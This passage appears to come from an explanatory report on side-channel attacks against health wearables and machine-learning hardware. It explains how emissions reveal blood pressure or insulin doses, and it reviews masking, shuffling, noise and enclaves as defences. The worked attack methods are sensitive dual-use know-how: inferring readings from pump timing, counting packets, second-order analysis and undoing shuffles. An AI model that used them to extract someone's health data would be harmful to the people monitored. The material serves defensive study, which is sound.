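The pump inflates the cuff above the patient's systolic pressure (the higher number in a blood pressure reading). The device then lowers the pressure in steps of about 9 millimetres of mercury. The pump takes longer to reach a higher pressure, so the attacker can look up the maximum pressure from how long the pump runs, then count the steps to find the lowest pressure. On this model, the systolic pressure was usually 27 to 36 below the maximum, and the diastolic pressure (the lower number) was usually no more than 9 above the lowest pressure.

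Suppose the pump runs long enough to reach 160 and the device then releases air in eight steps of 9. The lowest pressure is 160 − 8 × 9 = 88. The attacker takes the middle of each range and estimates a blood pressure of about 128 over 92.

Mosenia first tested the method on the sound of the pump. In 19 of 25 measurements, both estimates were within 8% of the monitor's readings. The failures happened mainly when the patient moved and the monitor reinflated the cuff, which an improved version of the method detects. Electromagnetic recordings gave equally accurate estimates and worked in noisy places. With a good antenna, the pump was detectable from 15 centimetres away and the steps from 10. With a simple loop of wire instead, these distances fell to 10 and 5 centimetres.

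The attack works because the patient's blood pressure determines how long a motor runs. The motor runs for seconds, so the attacker doesn't need a fast sensor or any knowledge of the chip's arithmetic. A constant-time neural network takes equally long for every ECG, so its running time doesn't reveal anything about the patient. The experiment shows that a medical wearable's emissions can reveal a health value, but it provides little evidence about whether an attacker could recover numbers from a watch's processor.

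Mosenia found a similar leak in the encrypted radio commands of an insulin pump's remote control. The remote sends one packet to start, one to confirm, and one for every 0.2 units of insulin in between, so seven packets mean a dose of (7 − 2) × 0.2 = 1 unit. Counting packets gave the right dose in all ten trials, and the method worked up to 6 metres away.

In *Side-channel attacks and countermeasures for heart rate retrieval from ECG characterization device*, Desai, Rodríguez González and colleagues (2025) came closer to the smartwatch scenario. They retrieved a heart rate from the power signal of a device that processes ECGs, then tested ways to hide the heart rate. The device was not a smartwatch, and a heart rate is much easier to recover than an ECG because the attacker only has to detect something that happens about once a second.

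A limited search of research papers and the web in December 2026 found no case of anyone recovering health data from the power draw of a commercial watch. The attack may be very difficult, or few people may have tried it. Xu and colleagues describe electromagnetic side channels in smartwatches as largely unexplored.

### Easier ways to get the same data

A watch is rarely the only place that holds its wearer's heart data. Help Net Security's *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem* (October 2026) follows an ECG from the watch to a phone, a cloud service and finally a cardiologist. The data can leak at every stage, even if it is encrypted in transit, because a cloud service usually decrypts it for analysis.

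The simplest attack is to open the health app on the wearer's unlocked phone. This requires no equipment and can reveal years of readings, already labelled with dates and results. *Breaking Fitness Records without Moving* (2017) mentions a man who learned from his wife's Fitbit data that she was pregnant. Someone with the password to the wearer's cloud account could read the same data from another country.

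An attacker near the wearer could also try to intercept the radio link. Du, Parthasarathy and Su, three students at MIT, used a USB radio receiver to record the Bluetooth traffic between a commercial heart-rate monitor and a phone. The two devices used a pairing method called Just Works, which doesn't check which device is at the other end, and the students report that an attacker could fully decrypt the data. A watch with a stronger pairing method would resist this attack, but the attack costs far less to try than measuring the processor's power consumption. Roche's basic equipment for attacking a security key cost about €10,000, even though he could open the key and keep it still.

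A company that wants data on many people would have even less reason to use a side channel, because a physical attack gives access to only one watch at a time. *Breaking Fitness Records without Moving* describes health insurers that offered discounts to customers who shared their activity logs, and websites that paid users for similar data. A breach of a cloud service can also expose many people's data at once.

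Physical access makes the most sense for an attacker who wants the neural network itself. A competitor can buy the watch, open it, remove components and record its power consumption for months without anyone noticing, and faces none of the obstacles to attacking a watch that someone is wearing.

Measuring a watch's power consumption to get the wearer's data could make sense against a carefully chosen person whose phone and accounts are well protected. The attacker would need the resources to intercept a delivery or a repair, or regular access to a place where the person sits. They might also want something that the watch never stores or sends, such as a pulse signal that it deletes after calculating a score. They would then have to get the signal while the watch is processing it, because the phone and the cloud have no copy.

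## Splitting data into random shares: masking and the MIT chip

Even with constant-time code, a chip's power draw varies with its data. Masking defends against this leak by splitting every value into random shares and computing only with the shares. The power draw still depends on the numbers the chip processes, but each of those numbers is random.

### Three shares of one value

In Boolean masking with three shares, the chip draws two random numbers, a₁ and a₂, and combines them with the value a to get the third share:

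a₃ = a XOR a₁ XOR a₂

XORing all three shares gives back a, because each random number cancels itself out. The chip might split the ECG sample 12 like this:

| | Bits | Number of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ (random) | 01101010 | 4 |
| a₂ (random) | 11000001 | 3 |
| a₃ (calculated) | 10100111 | 5 |
| a₁ XOR a₂ XOR a₃ | 00001100 | 2 |

The next time the sensor measures a 12, the chip draws new random numbers and gets three different shares.

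A single bit can be split into three shares in four ways. A 0 can become 000, 011, 101 or 110, and a 1 can become 001, 010, 100 or 111. In both lists, each share is 1 exactly half the time, so an attacker who measures one share perfectly learns nothing about the bit. Measuring two shares doesn't help either, because any two shares take the values 00, 01, 10 and 11 once each in both lists. The attacker needs all three shares to determine the bit.

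Correlation power analysis in its usual form then fails. The attacker predicts the power consumption from a guessed value of a, but the Hamming weight of each share has the same probability distribution whatever a is.

### Computing on the shares

The chip must never recombine the shares during the computation, since the plain value would then appear on its wires. XOR is simple to compute under this rule. The chip XORs the first shares of a and b, then the second shares, then the third, and the three results are valid shares of a XOR b.

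AND gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, and it can't be computed separately on each pair of matching shares. For example, if a = 1 is split into (1,0,0) and b = 1 into (0,1,0), ANDing the matching shares gives (0,0,0), which combines to 0 instead of the correct 1.

The chip has to multiply out the brackets, as in ordinary algebra:

a AND b = (a₁ XOR a₂ XOR a₃) AND (b₁ XOR b₂ XOR b₃)

This gives nine products, such as a₁b₂, which the chip XORs together in three groups. Each group produces one share of the result:

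| Output share | Products | With a = (1,0,0), b = (0,1,0) | Input shares it ignores |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | a₂b₂, a₂b₃, a₃b₂ | 0 XOR 0 XOR 0 = 0 | a₁, b₁ |
| p₂ | a₃b₃, a₃b₁, a₁b₃ | 0 XOR 0 XOR 0 = 0 | a₂, b₂ |
| p₃ | a₁b₁, a₁b₂, a₂b₁ | 0 XOR 1 XOR 0 = 1 | a₃, b₃ |

The output shares (0,0,1) combine to 1, as they should.

The output shares in this version are still not evenly random, and the next operation needs them to be. If a and b are both 0, 7 of the 16 equally likely ways to split them give the output shares (0,0,0), while each of the three other valid outputs comes up only 3 times. To fix this, the chip generates a fresh random bit r and XORs r into p₁, a₁r and b₁r into p₂, and all three terms into p₃. The extra terms make each valid output equally likely, and they cancel when the shares are combined. In the example, r = 1 changes the output shares to (1,1,1), which still combine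 to 1.

### Glitches

In the table, each output share is computed without one share of each input. This layout protects against a physical effect called a glitch. Signals on a chip don't all arrive at the same moment, so a gate's output can briefly take a wrong value before settling, which also draws power.

*BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) gives an example from an older masked AND gate with two shares. Part of the gate computes r XOR a₁b₁ XOR a₁b₂, where r is a random bit. If r arrives late, the wire briefly carries only a₁b₁ XOR a₁b₂, which equals a₁ AND (b₁ XOR b₂), or a₁ AND b. The wire then exposes the secret bit b whenever a₁ is 1, even though the masking is correct in theory.

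In the three-share AND, the circuit for p₁ has no connection to a₁ or b₁. Whatever order its signals arrive in, it can only combine shares 2 and 3, which reveal nothing without share 1. The method needs three shares because products such as a₁b₂ involve both shares 1 and 2. With only two shares, an output share containing that product could not leave either one out. A masking scheme in which each output share leaves out one input share is called a threshold implementation, which Nikova and colleagues introduced in 2006. Dubey and colleagues instead kept two shares and added small stores that hold each signal until the others arrive. They regard threshold gates as potentially more secure but with higher overhead.

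### The MIT chip

A neural network performs many AND operations. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers by long multiplication starts with 64 ANDs, one for each pair of bits, and adding the results requires more ANDs to compute the carries. A threshold implementation replaces each AND with nine products and also needs random bits.

Maji, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) built a chip that does this, described in *A Threshold-Implementation-Based Neural-Network Accelerator*. It is the chip in the MIT News article about the smartwatch. The paper gives health monitors with patient-specific classifiers as an example of what needs protection. *Previous Projects*, a page from one designer's laboratory at IISc, describes the chip as the first custom chip of its kind to protect both a network's weights and its inputs.

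*Attacking & Defending Embedded Neural Network Implementations against Power Side-Channel Attacks*, a set of slides by Maji, describes the chip's design. The chip splits the input into shares before the first layer, computes every layer on shares, and combines them only at the end to output a class. It can run fully connected networks and one-dimensional convolutional networks, which suit recordings such as ECGs. Its weights have several bits, unlike those of a binary network.

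The chip stores the weights encrypted in memory. Decrypting them involves computing on secret data, so the chip does it in a unit with its own side-channel protection. The cipher, Trivium, also generates the chip's random bits, and the designers masked that generator too. Without this masking, an attacker who could read the random bits from the power trace might be able to undo the chip's other masking. According to MIT News, encrypting the weights in groups also reduces the memory the chip needs.

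The designers reduced the overhead of masking with a function that lets the network skip some multiplications. Maji told MIT News that the network loses some accuracy as a result, so a designer has to choose the network and the chip's structure together.

Masking doesn't automatically stop horizontal analysis, in which the attacker compares many operations inside one trace. Suppose the chip splits an ECG sample once and uses the same three shares in all 48 multiplications of the earlier example. Each share is then a fixed unknown number during that run, just as the unmasked sample was. An attacker who knows the weights could try to recover the shares one at a time and XOR them to get the sample. If the chip split the sample again for each multiplication, the shares would no longer stay fixed. The 2023 journal version, *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power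 And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures*, reports that the chip protects its inputs against horizontal analysis. For a wearer, this is the design's most important feature, because each heartbeat gives the attacker only one trace.

The journal version also covers electromagnetic attacks, which MIT News had described in 2022 as future work. The demonstration chip measures 0.159 square millimetres and runs at up to 125 megahertz.

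MIT News reports that the team also tested the chip with biomedical signal data to make sure it would work in a realistic application. The article doesn't name the signal, and it presents this test as separate from the attacks. Nobody has reported putting the chip in a watch.

### The leakage test

To judge a masked design, researchers usually look for any dependence on the data at all, which is quicker than trying every possible attack. In the common fixed-versus-random test, they run the device many times on one fixed input and many times on random inputs. At each instant of the trace, they then compare the two groups using a formula that Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, write as

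t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r)

μ is a group's average power, σ² is its variance and N is its number of traces. The subscripts f and r denote the fixed and random groups. An absolute t-value above 4.5 usually indicates leakage. For large groups, chance alone produces such a value at a given instant about 7 times in a million.

Suppose the averages differ by 0.2 millivolts and both groups have a standard deviation of 2 millivolts. With 1,000 traces in each group, t is about 2.2 and the device passes, but with 5,000 in each, t is 5 and it fails. The leak is the same size in both cases, so a pass means little unless the number of traces is also reported.

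Maji's slides show the test results for multiply-accumulate operations. The unprotected version crossed the threshold after about 1,200 traces, while the masked version stayed below it for 2 million. MIT News reports that in actual attacks, the researchers recovered hidden information from the unprotected version after about 1,000 traces but failed to recover it from the masked one after 2 million.

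The second number is about 1,700 times the first. Since t grows with the square root of the number of traces, the comparison shows only that any remaining difference between the averages is at least 40 times smaller relative to the noise. The difference could be much smaller still, or zero, but the test can't distinguish these possibilities.

Someone stealing weights from their own copy of a device can realistically collect two million traces. Dubey and colleagues collected that many in a week from *BoMaNet*, their own masked design. A watch that runs a network every two hours would need more than 450 years to produce them, so someone attacking the wearer would instead use profiling or horizontal analysis on one trace. A test that averages over many traces doesn't directly measure how well those methods would work.

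### What the protection costs

Maji's slides and the journal version give these costs, with the energy and time averaged over 50 multiply-accumulates:

| | Unprotected | Masked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per multiply-accumulate | 2.1 picojoules | 11.5 picojoules | 5.5 |
| Chip area, including memory | | | 1.64 |
| Time | | | 1.4 |

The 5.5-fold increase is in energy per operation, although MIT News describes it as an increase in power. Each operation also takes longer, so the chip's power while computing rises by less, about fourfold at the same clock speed.

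A factor of 5.5 sounds prohibitive for a device with a small battery, but it applies to a very small amount of energy. Take a watch that does 100,000 multiply-accumulates a second all day. That is almost six times the rate needed to run the first layer of the earlier example continuously. Masking adds 9.4 picojoules to each operation:

9.4 × 10⁻¹² joules × 100,000 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 0.08 joules a day

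A watch battery of about 300 milliampere-hours stores about 4,000 joules, so masking would use about 0.002% of a full charge each day. Masking a network that needed a thousand times as many operations would use only about 2%.

This estimate covers the arithmetic, but not the energy for the sensor, the filtering, moving data to the accelerator, or the static current of the extra circuits. It also assumes that the watch has a dedicated chip like MIT's. A watch that runs its network as software on a general-purpose processor uses much more energy per operation even before masking. The estimate also excludes the manufacturer's costs, such as a larger chip, a new design and testing. Still, for a small network on dedicated hardware, battery life looks like a weak argument against masking.

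Ingrid Verbauwhede, a hardware-security researcher at KU Leuven who didn't work on the chip, told MIT News that masking doesn't have to add much overhead. She credited using arithmetic units that are easy to mask and designing in security from the start.

### Other masked networks

#### MaskedNet and the sign bit

The first masked neural network in hardware split its numbers by subtraction instead of XOR. Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019), in *MaskedNet*, replaced each input a with a random number r and the difference a − r. This arithmetic masking suits a neuron, which mostly adds. The example neuron with weights −1, 2 and −1 and a bias of −4 shows how it works:

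| | First sample | Second sample | Third sample | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Random share | 100 | 7 | 50 | −136 |
| Difference | −97 | 5 | −45 | 152 |

The chip computes the two lower sums separately. Together they make 16, and with the bias the neuron gets its usual 12.

The sign of each difference leaks information about the sample. If r is a random number from 0 to 255, a sample of 12 produces a negative difference 95% of the time, while a sample of 200 does so only 21% of the time. Cryptographic software avoids this by letting numbers wrap around, so that 12 − 100 becomes 168 and every result from 0 to 255 is equally likely. Ordinary neural networks don't use wrap-around arithmetic, so Dubey and colleagues left the sign bit unmasked and computed it with special circuits that draw nearly the same power for a 0 as for a 1. The remaining difference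 was detectable after about 40,000 traces.

The masked design was tested on an FPGA with a binary network that recognizes handwritten digits. With the random-number generator switched off, an attack on the weights succeeded after 200 power traces. With it on, the same attack still failed with 100,000. The masked network took 7,248 clock cycles per picture, compared with 3,192 for the unmasked one.

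#### BoMaNet

*BoMaNet*, from the same researchers, closes the gap at the sign bit by using Boolean masking for every step, including the additions and the final choice of the largest sum. Its 20-bit masked adder takes 100 cycles per addition. If the chip waited for each sum before starting the next, the network would run hundreds of times slower. Instead, the chip works on 101 neurons in turn, so the adder can start a new addition every cycle. The network then took only 3.5% longer than the unmasked version, but the chip area grew 5.9 times, mostly to store the 101 unfinished sums.

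This also explains why Maji's comparison gives *BoMaNet* a latency 101 times that of an unmasked design. That figure is for 50 multiply-accumulates in isolation, too few to keep the adder busy.

In the follow-up *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues tried different adders and reduced the combined measure of area and time from 5.4 to 4.7 times that of the unmasked design.

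*BoMaNet* passed the leakage test with 2 million traces, except at the very beginning, where the chip loads the picture's pixels unmasked and the t-value exceeds 4.5. Dubey and colleagues don't count this as a failure, because they set out to protect the weights and assume that the attacker already knows the inputs. On a watch the inputs are the wearer's heart signal, so the remaining leak would be in the wearer's private data. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise such a network as masked even though it protects the company's weights and not the wearer's heart signal.

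#### Networks built for masking

Changing the network is another way to avoid the sign problem. In *A Full-Stack Approach for Side-Channel Secure ML Hardware*, Dubey and Aysu describe ModuloNET, a network whose sums wrap around at 32,768, so that arithmetic masking works as it does in cryptography. ModuloNET needs about 39% fewer logic elements than *BoMaNet* and takes about the same number of cycles.

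They also built a masked coprocessor that programmers control from ordinary C code, where they can switch masking on or off for each layer. A correlation attack succeeded on the unmasked version after 6,000 traces but failed on the masked version after a million. When they left a single layer unmasked, the leakage test detected leakage in exactly that part of the trace. A watchmaker could save energy by masking only some layers, though the first would be a bad one to leave unmasked because it receives the sensor data directly.

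The fully masked version again failed the test while loading the input. The failure disappeared when Dubey and Aysu prepared the shares before the computation instead of during it.

#### Masking in software

All these designs need new hardware. *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues, 2022) instead implements masked networks in software for ordinary processors. Its motivating example is a network for wearables that sorts motion readings into 14 activities. The paper first shows that, without masking, 10,000 power traces are enough to produce a clear correlation with one of the network's weights.

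Their program splits each number into two arithmetic shares that wrap around like ordinary 32-bit integers. Multiplying two shared numbers takes four multiplications instead of one. ReLU is much harder to mask, because the program has to find a number's sign without reassembling the number. Masked ReLU takes 36 multiplications and 130 bitwise operations, but it runs only once per neuron.

Generating random numbers slowed the masked networks more than anything else. With new random numbers for every weight and operation, fully connected networks ran about 30 times slower than the unmasked versions. Athanasiou and colleagues then proved that the neurons in a layer could share random numbers without weakening the protection against an attacker who observes one intermediate value at a time. A layer with 250 inputs and 15 neurons needs 3,885 random numbers in the original scheme and 9 when the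 neurons share them. Sharing reduced the slowdown to about 5.5 times, including on a Cortex-M4, and to between 2 and 3.5 times for convolutional networks. Accuracy changed by no more than about a third of a percentage point.

The saving could expose the shape of a wearer's heartbeat. If the program hides every sample in a recording by subtracting the same random number, the hidden recording is the real one shifted up or down (apart from any wrap-around). An attacker who could read those hidden samples from a single trace would have the heartbeat's shape without learning the random number. The proof doesn't rule this out, since the attack uses many values at once, and the method was designed to protect weights.

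#### Masked designs since 2025

In *ARMOR*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) speed up masked software for binary networks. Both the activation function and the final choice of the largest sum depend on finding a sign bit, which *ARMOR* does faster by using tables of precomputed results. They also removed faulty masked operations that had lowered accuracy in earlier work. They report 42% better performance than Athanasiou and colleagues' software. They mention wearables as a reason for the work, but their published code measures speed on Intel and AMD processors, using a network for handwritten digits.

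The table compares the main designs. The last column gives the number of traces after which the masked version still showed no leak in the averages, except that *BoMaNet* leaked while loading inputs.

| Design | Runs on | Network | Cost of masking | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MaskedNet* | FPGA | binary | 2.3× time, 2.3× area | 100,000 |
| *BoMaNet* | FPGA | binary | 1.04× time, 5.9× area | 2 million |
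| Athanasiou and colleagues | ordinary processors | several types | 2.3–5.6× time | 1 million |
| MIT chip | custom chip | weights of several bits | 1.4× time, 1.64× area, 5.5× energy | 2 million |

The trace counts can't be used to rank the defenses, because the researchers used different equipment and chose when to stop collecting traces. *MaskedNet*'s count also comes from a failed attack on the weights, and resisting such an attack is a less demanding standard than passing the general leakage test.

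These defenses can't be added to an existing device with a fixed accelerator. Kurian and colleagues explain that masking replaces a chip's basic operations with protected ones, which is impossible on a finished product such as Google's Edge TPU. For that chip, they instead switch at random between several trained versions of each layer's weights, which reduces leakage of the weights. Maitreyi Ashok, who led work on a later protected accelerator at MIT that computes inside its memory, told MIT News that adding even minimal security to a finished design is "prohibitively expensive".

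### Attacks that combine shares

The standard leakage test compares averages, and masking can keep the averages equal while another property of the power still changes. Take one bit split into two shares, and suppose the power at some instant depends on how many of the two shares are 1:

| Secret bit | Possible shares | Number of 1s | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 or 11 | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
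| 1 | 01 or 10 | always 1 | 1 | 0 |

The average is 1 in both cases, so the design passes, but the variance depends on the bit. An attacker subtracts the average from every reading and squares the result, which turns the difference in variance into a difference in averages. The usual correlation attack then works on the squared readings. Cryptographers call this a second-order attack because it combines two shares.

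A second-order attack broke the masked design in *MaskedNet* with about 3,700 traces, less than 20 times the 200 that the original attack needed. But the measurement board had little noise, and masking works better with more noise because a second-order attack squares each reading, which magnifies the noise. If the noise variance is already large and rises tenfold, an ordinary attack needs about ten times as many traces, while a second-order attack needs about a hundred times as many. Masking therefore works best on a chip that is already hard to measure, as a busy smartwatch processor probably is.

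Other masked networks have the same weakness. Athanasiou and colleagues' software showed no leak in the averages after a million traces, but it failed a test of the variance. *BoMaNet* as a whole passed a variance test with a million traces. When its designers slowed down the clock and measured 32 copies of one masked AND gate, the gates failed the variance test within 500,000 traces. The designers expected this because they had built the gate to resist only first-order attacks. They took the result as evidence that their equipment was sensitive enough. The 2021 follow-up added random reordering of operations to hinder a simple second-order attack.

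Three shares don't guarantee protection against second-order attacks either. In the threshold AND, the circuit for p₁ handles shares 2 and 3, and the circuit for p₂ handles shares 3 and 1. An attacker who combines the power consumption of both circuits has a signal that depends on all three shares. Designers can use more shares to resist higher-order attacks, but the number of products in an AND grows with the square of the number of shares. Dubey and colleagues also warn that simply extending a masking scheme to more shares has produced flawed designs.

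### Why a proof doesn't settle it

Designers can prove that a masked circuit is secure, but the proof applies only to a model of the chip. In the simplest model, the attacker can read any one wire, and the designer shows that no single wire depends on the secret. In a stricter model, the attacker can also read everything that a glitch could bring onto that wire. Real chips can behave in ways that neither model includes.

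The most familiar example comes from the Hamming distance. Suppose a program splits a sample of 12 into the shares 01101010 and 01100110, and the processor writes the second into the register that holds the first. The bits that flip are those where the shares differ, and marking them with 1s gives 00001100, which is 12 in binary. The power draw therefore depends on the sample, even though the program never combined the shares. With three shares, overwriting one with another still leaves the sample hidden by the third.

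A programmer can avoid such collisions only by knowing which register the processor will use and when. This is very difficult on more powerful processors, which rearrange instructions while running them. Desmet, Kundu and Verbauwhede (2026), in *Masking Out of Order*, measured masked cryptographic software on such processors and found that the processors violate the assumptions behind the proofs. They didn't test neural networks, but masked neural-network software relies on the same assumptions. Heat may also be a problem. *Make Shuffling Great Again* cites a 2024 study by Mehta and colleagues on heat-induced power leakage in masked neural networks.

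The circuit that splits the data into shares has to handle the plain sample. Dubey and Aysu's proof assumes that an attacker can't observe this circuit, which they describe as a common assumption in the field. Athanasiou and colleagues generated their shares on a separate control unit, so the traces in their leakage test didn't include that step. Both choices are reasonable for protecting weights from someone who picks the inputs, but an attacker interested in the wearer wants the plain sample.

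On a watch, each sample exists in plain form before it reaches the masked accelerator. The analog-to-digital converter produces it, and Zewe reported that converters leak through their own supply current. A filter may then process it. To protect the signal throughout, a manufacturer would have to secure the converter, mask the filter, and split each sample into shares as soon as the converter produces it. The network's answer also needs protection, because the MIT chip combines its shares to output the class, and a result such as "atrial fibrillation" then goes to the watch's main processor as an unmasked number.

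## Shuffling, noise, isolation and encrypted computation

Masking changes the numbers that a chip processes. A manufacturer can also change the order in which the chip processes them, hide the signal with noise, restrict access to the memory, or send encrypted data to another machine. Each method interferes with a different part of an attack, and one device can combine several.

### Shuffling the multiplications

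In horizontal analysis, the attacker has to know which part of the trace corresponds to which weight. Shuffling hides this by running the multiplications in a new random order at every inference. The network's answer stays the same because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Batina and colleagues suggested this defence in the 2018 paper that presented their single-measurement attack.

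In the earlier example of horizontal analysis, the secret sample was 6 and the weights were 3, 5, 7 and 9. Suppose the chip now uses them in the order 7, 3, 9, 5, but the attacker still assumes the old order:

| Weight assumed | Weight used | Reading (mV) | Predicted 1s if input is 6 | If 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 120 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 113 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 9 | 126 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 124 | 4 | 5 |
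| **Correlation** | | | **−0.23** | **0.99** |

The right value, 6, had a correlation of 0.99 before shuffling. Now the wrong value of 13 has it instead.

### Why the number of orders overstates the protection

Batina and colleagues recommended at least 40 multiplications per input for a reliable attack. Forty multiplications can run in 40!, or about 8 × 10⁴⁷, different orders, more than the number of 128-bit AES keys. Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues (2023) base their security estimates in *BlackJack* on such numbers. For a neuron with 64 weights, they calculate that an attacker recording 1,000 traces a second would need about 4 × 10⁷⁸ years.

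But an attacker doesn't have to try every order, because with 40 shuffled multiplications, the targeted one still occurs at any given moment in about one trace out of 40. This reduces the correlation at that moment about 40-fold. Dubey and colleagues cite the rule that the number of traces needed grows with the square of this reduction, here 1,600-fold. For 64 weights, the factor is 4,096. The attack on Ganesan and colleagues' unprotected network needed 100 traces, so by this rule it would need about 410,000 with 64 shuffled weights, which would take about seven minutes to collect at 1,000 traces a second.

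Their experiments don't contradict this estimate. Without shuffling, 30 traces were enough to recover 16 weights, so by this rule, recovering them with shuffling would take about 7,700 traces, and their experiments with shuffling stopped at 1,000.

The attacker can do better still by adding up the readings from all 40 positions. The sum always includes the wanted multiplication, and the other 39 act as noise. According to *Shuffling Against Side-Channel Attacks* by Veyrat-Charvillon, Medwed and colleagues, this reduces the correlation only by a factor of the square root of the number of positions. With 40 positions, the attacker needs about 40 times as many traces as without shuffling.

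Both methods need many traces, so they work on weights but not on a heartbeat. An attacker with only one trace of a heart sample can still use its readings, because shuffling changes only their order. If the attacker has profiled the chip, they can convert the four readings in the table into counts of three, two, four and four 1s. An input of 6 produces those counts in some order, while an input of 13 would produce two, four, five and five. A low-noise chip could therefore reveal much about a sample even if the shuffled order stayed secret.

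The order may not stay secret either. The chip has to load each weight before using it, and loading it leaks how many 1s it contains. An attacker who knows the weights can use this to narrow down which one is in use. Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues found a similar indirect leak in shuffled AES software, where small differences between registers showed which operation was running. They conclude that shuffling can amplify the noise a device already has but can't create any.

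### How a shuffling routine reveals the order

The usual shuffling routine, Fisher-Yates, works backwards through a list and swaps each item with one at a random position up to and including its own. To choose the position, it divides a random number by the number of items left and keeps the remainder. This is how it could produce the order in the example, counting positions from 0:

| Random number | Items left | Remainder | Positions to swap | List afterwards |
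|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | | | 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| 13 | 4 | 1 | 3 and 1 | 3, 9, 7, 5 |
| 22 | 3 | 1 | 2 and 1 | 3, 7, 9, 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 7, 3, 9, 5 |

A Cortex-M0+ does this division in software, and the division's duration and power draw depend on the numbers, as with the division by 255 that exposed whole pixels. The attacker already knows the divisor, because it falls by one at each step. Ganesan and colleagues trained classifiers that identified the random number from a single trace with 100% accuracy. The attacker can then repeat the swaps, put the pieces of the trace back in order and continue as if there had been no shuffling. The attack needs only one trace, so it should also work for a heartbeat.

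*Make Shuffling Great Again* proposes a routine that disguises the random number before dividing it. Suppose the number is 12 and seven items are left, so the true remainder is 5. The routine multiplies 12 by a secret number, 3, and adds a random multiple of 7, say 28, to get 64. Dividing 64 by 7 leaves 1. An attacker who measures this division may learn both 64 and 1, but neither reveals the true remainder. The routine then multiplies the 1 by a second secret number, 5, to recover the true remainder. The two secrets cancel out because 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves 1 when divided by 7.

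The last multiplication uses doubling, adding and subtracting to avoid a second division. As published, it subtracts the divisor only when the running value is large enough. A programmer would have to write this step in constant time, or it could leak too.

The paper tested the defence on a Cortex-M4 with a network that had seven inputs. The attack needed a few hundred traces to recover an unprotected weight, so by the square rule it should need roughly 10,000 to 25,000 with shuffling. After 50,000 traces, it had still recovered only the weight's sign. The defence did better than the rule suggests, but the attack looked at each moment separately and did not add up the readings from all seven positions.

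The design has a weakness that these tests don't cover. It shuffles the samples once per layer and uses the same order in every neuron, so the sample that comes third in one neuron comes third in all of them. The attacker can collect the third multiplication from every neuron and test each possible original position with each possible value. With seven inputs and 8-bit samples, that takes 7 × 256 = 1,792 guesses instead of 256. If the layer has enough neurons, the best guess reveals the sample's value and its original position.

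### What shuffling costs

Reusing one order keeps the slowdown small. The protected networks in *Make Shuffling Great Again* ran 4% to 10% slower than unprotected ones. The software version that Ganesan and colleagues measured draws a new order for every neuron and slowed seven machine-learning programs by 101% on average. One of them, a network that detects abnormal ECG readings, ran 75% slower. The two papers used different processors and number formats, so the comparison is rough.

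A dedicated circuit is much faster. Ganesan and colleagues designed one that splits the operations into 16 groups and uses random bits to pick the next group, which avoids the division. It slowed the ECG network by only 1.2%, and added about 2.5% to the chip's area and 3.3% to its power. But it can't produce every order. For example, ten operations in two groups have 252 possible orders instead of 3.6 million. The researchers got the speed, area and power figures from simulations and design software. For the attack tests, they loaded precomputed orders into an ordinary chip.

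*ShuffleV* (Narkthong, Luo and Xu, 2025) also puts the shuffling in hardware, using a processor that randomly changes the order of execution to resist electromagnetic attacks.

The shuffling method that needs the least extra hardware runs operations in their usual order but starts at a random one. Dubey and colleagues added this to their masked network using 16 extra logic elements, on top of more than 8,700. With 1,024 neurons, they estimate that it increases the number of power traces an attacker needs about a million-fold. But Veyrat-Charvillon and colleagues found that, on a real 8-bit microcontroller, AES with 16 possible starting points was as easy to attack as unprotected AES. Every step leaked a little about the starting point, and the attacker could combine the leakage from all 16 steps. A computer can still try every starting point in a network with 1,024 of them.

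### Noise, random delays and supply filters

Noise makes each reading less informative. By the earlier formula, each halving of the correlation roughly quadruples the number of traces needed, from about 160 at a correlation of 0.4 to 680 at 0.2 and 2,750 at 0.1. Halving the correlation requires about four times the noise variance on a chip that is already noisy, but about 73 times on the textbook microcontroller, whose signal-to-noise ratio was 23. A noise generator also draws power, so this defence could use a lot of it on a leaky chip.

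An attacker who wants the weights can overcome noise by recording for longer. At 1,000 traces a second, going from 680 traces to 2,750 takes about two more seconds. An attacker who wants a heart sample can't do this, because the sample passes through the first layer only once. In the earlier example, 48 multiplications per sample were enough at a correlation of about 0.65. If noise halves the correlation, the attacker needs about 250 multiplications but still has only 48. By the same formula, about 14 of the 255 wrong values would fit the trace better than the right one. The attacker could rule some of them out by comparing neighbouring samples, so the reconstruction would get worse gradually as noise increased.

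Random delays shift operations so that they no longer line up from one trace to the next, but attackers can often realign them. MACPruning, the defence that skips some multiplications at random, has a similar effect on timing. An ordinary correlation attack on it found only 3 of 25 important weights. *Double Strike* searched the traces for the distinct patterns of skipped and completed multiplications, cut out the useful pieces and joined them together, after which the same attack found 24.

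Delays probably protect a single heartbeat even less, because horizontal analysis already begins by finding and aligning the multiplications within one trace. Dummy multiplications would be harder to remove, but only if they look exactly like real ones.

A supply filter smooths the current before it reaches the attacker's measuring point. In the earlier example, a common capacitor weakened the fast part of the signal about a hundredfold, and no realistic first layer has enough multiplications to make up for that. A filter is cheap and takes no computing time. It protects against a tampered charger or battery, but not against someone who opens the watch and measures on the chip's side of the filter or holds a coil over the processor.

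### Enclaves and encrypted memory

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor whose data other programs can't read, even if they control the operating system. Memory encryption protects data stored outside the processor. Together they can stop a malicious app from reading the heart signal and stop a thief from copying the weights out of a memory chip.

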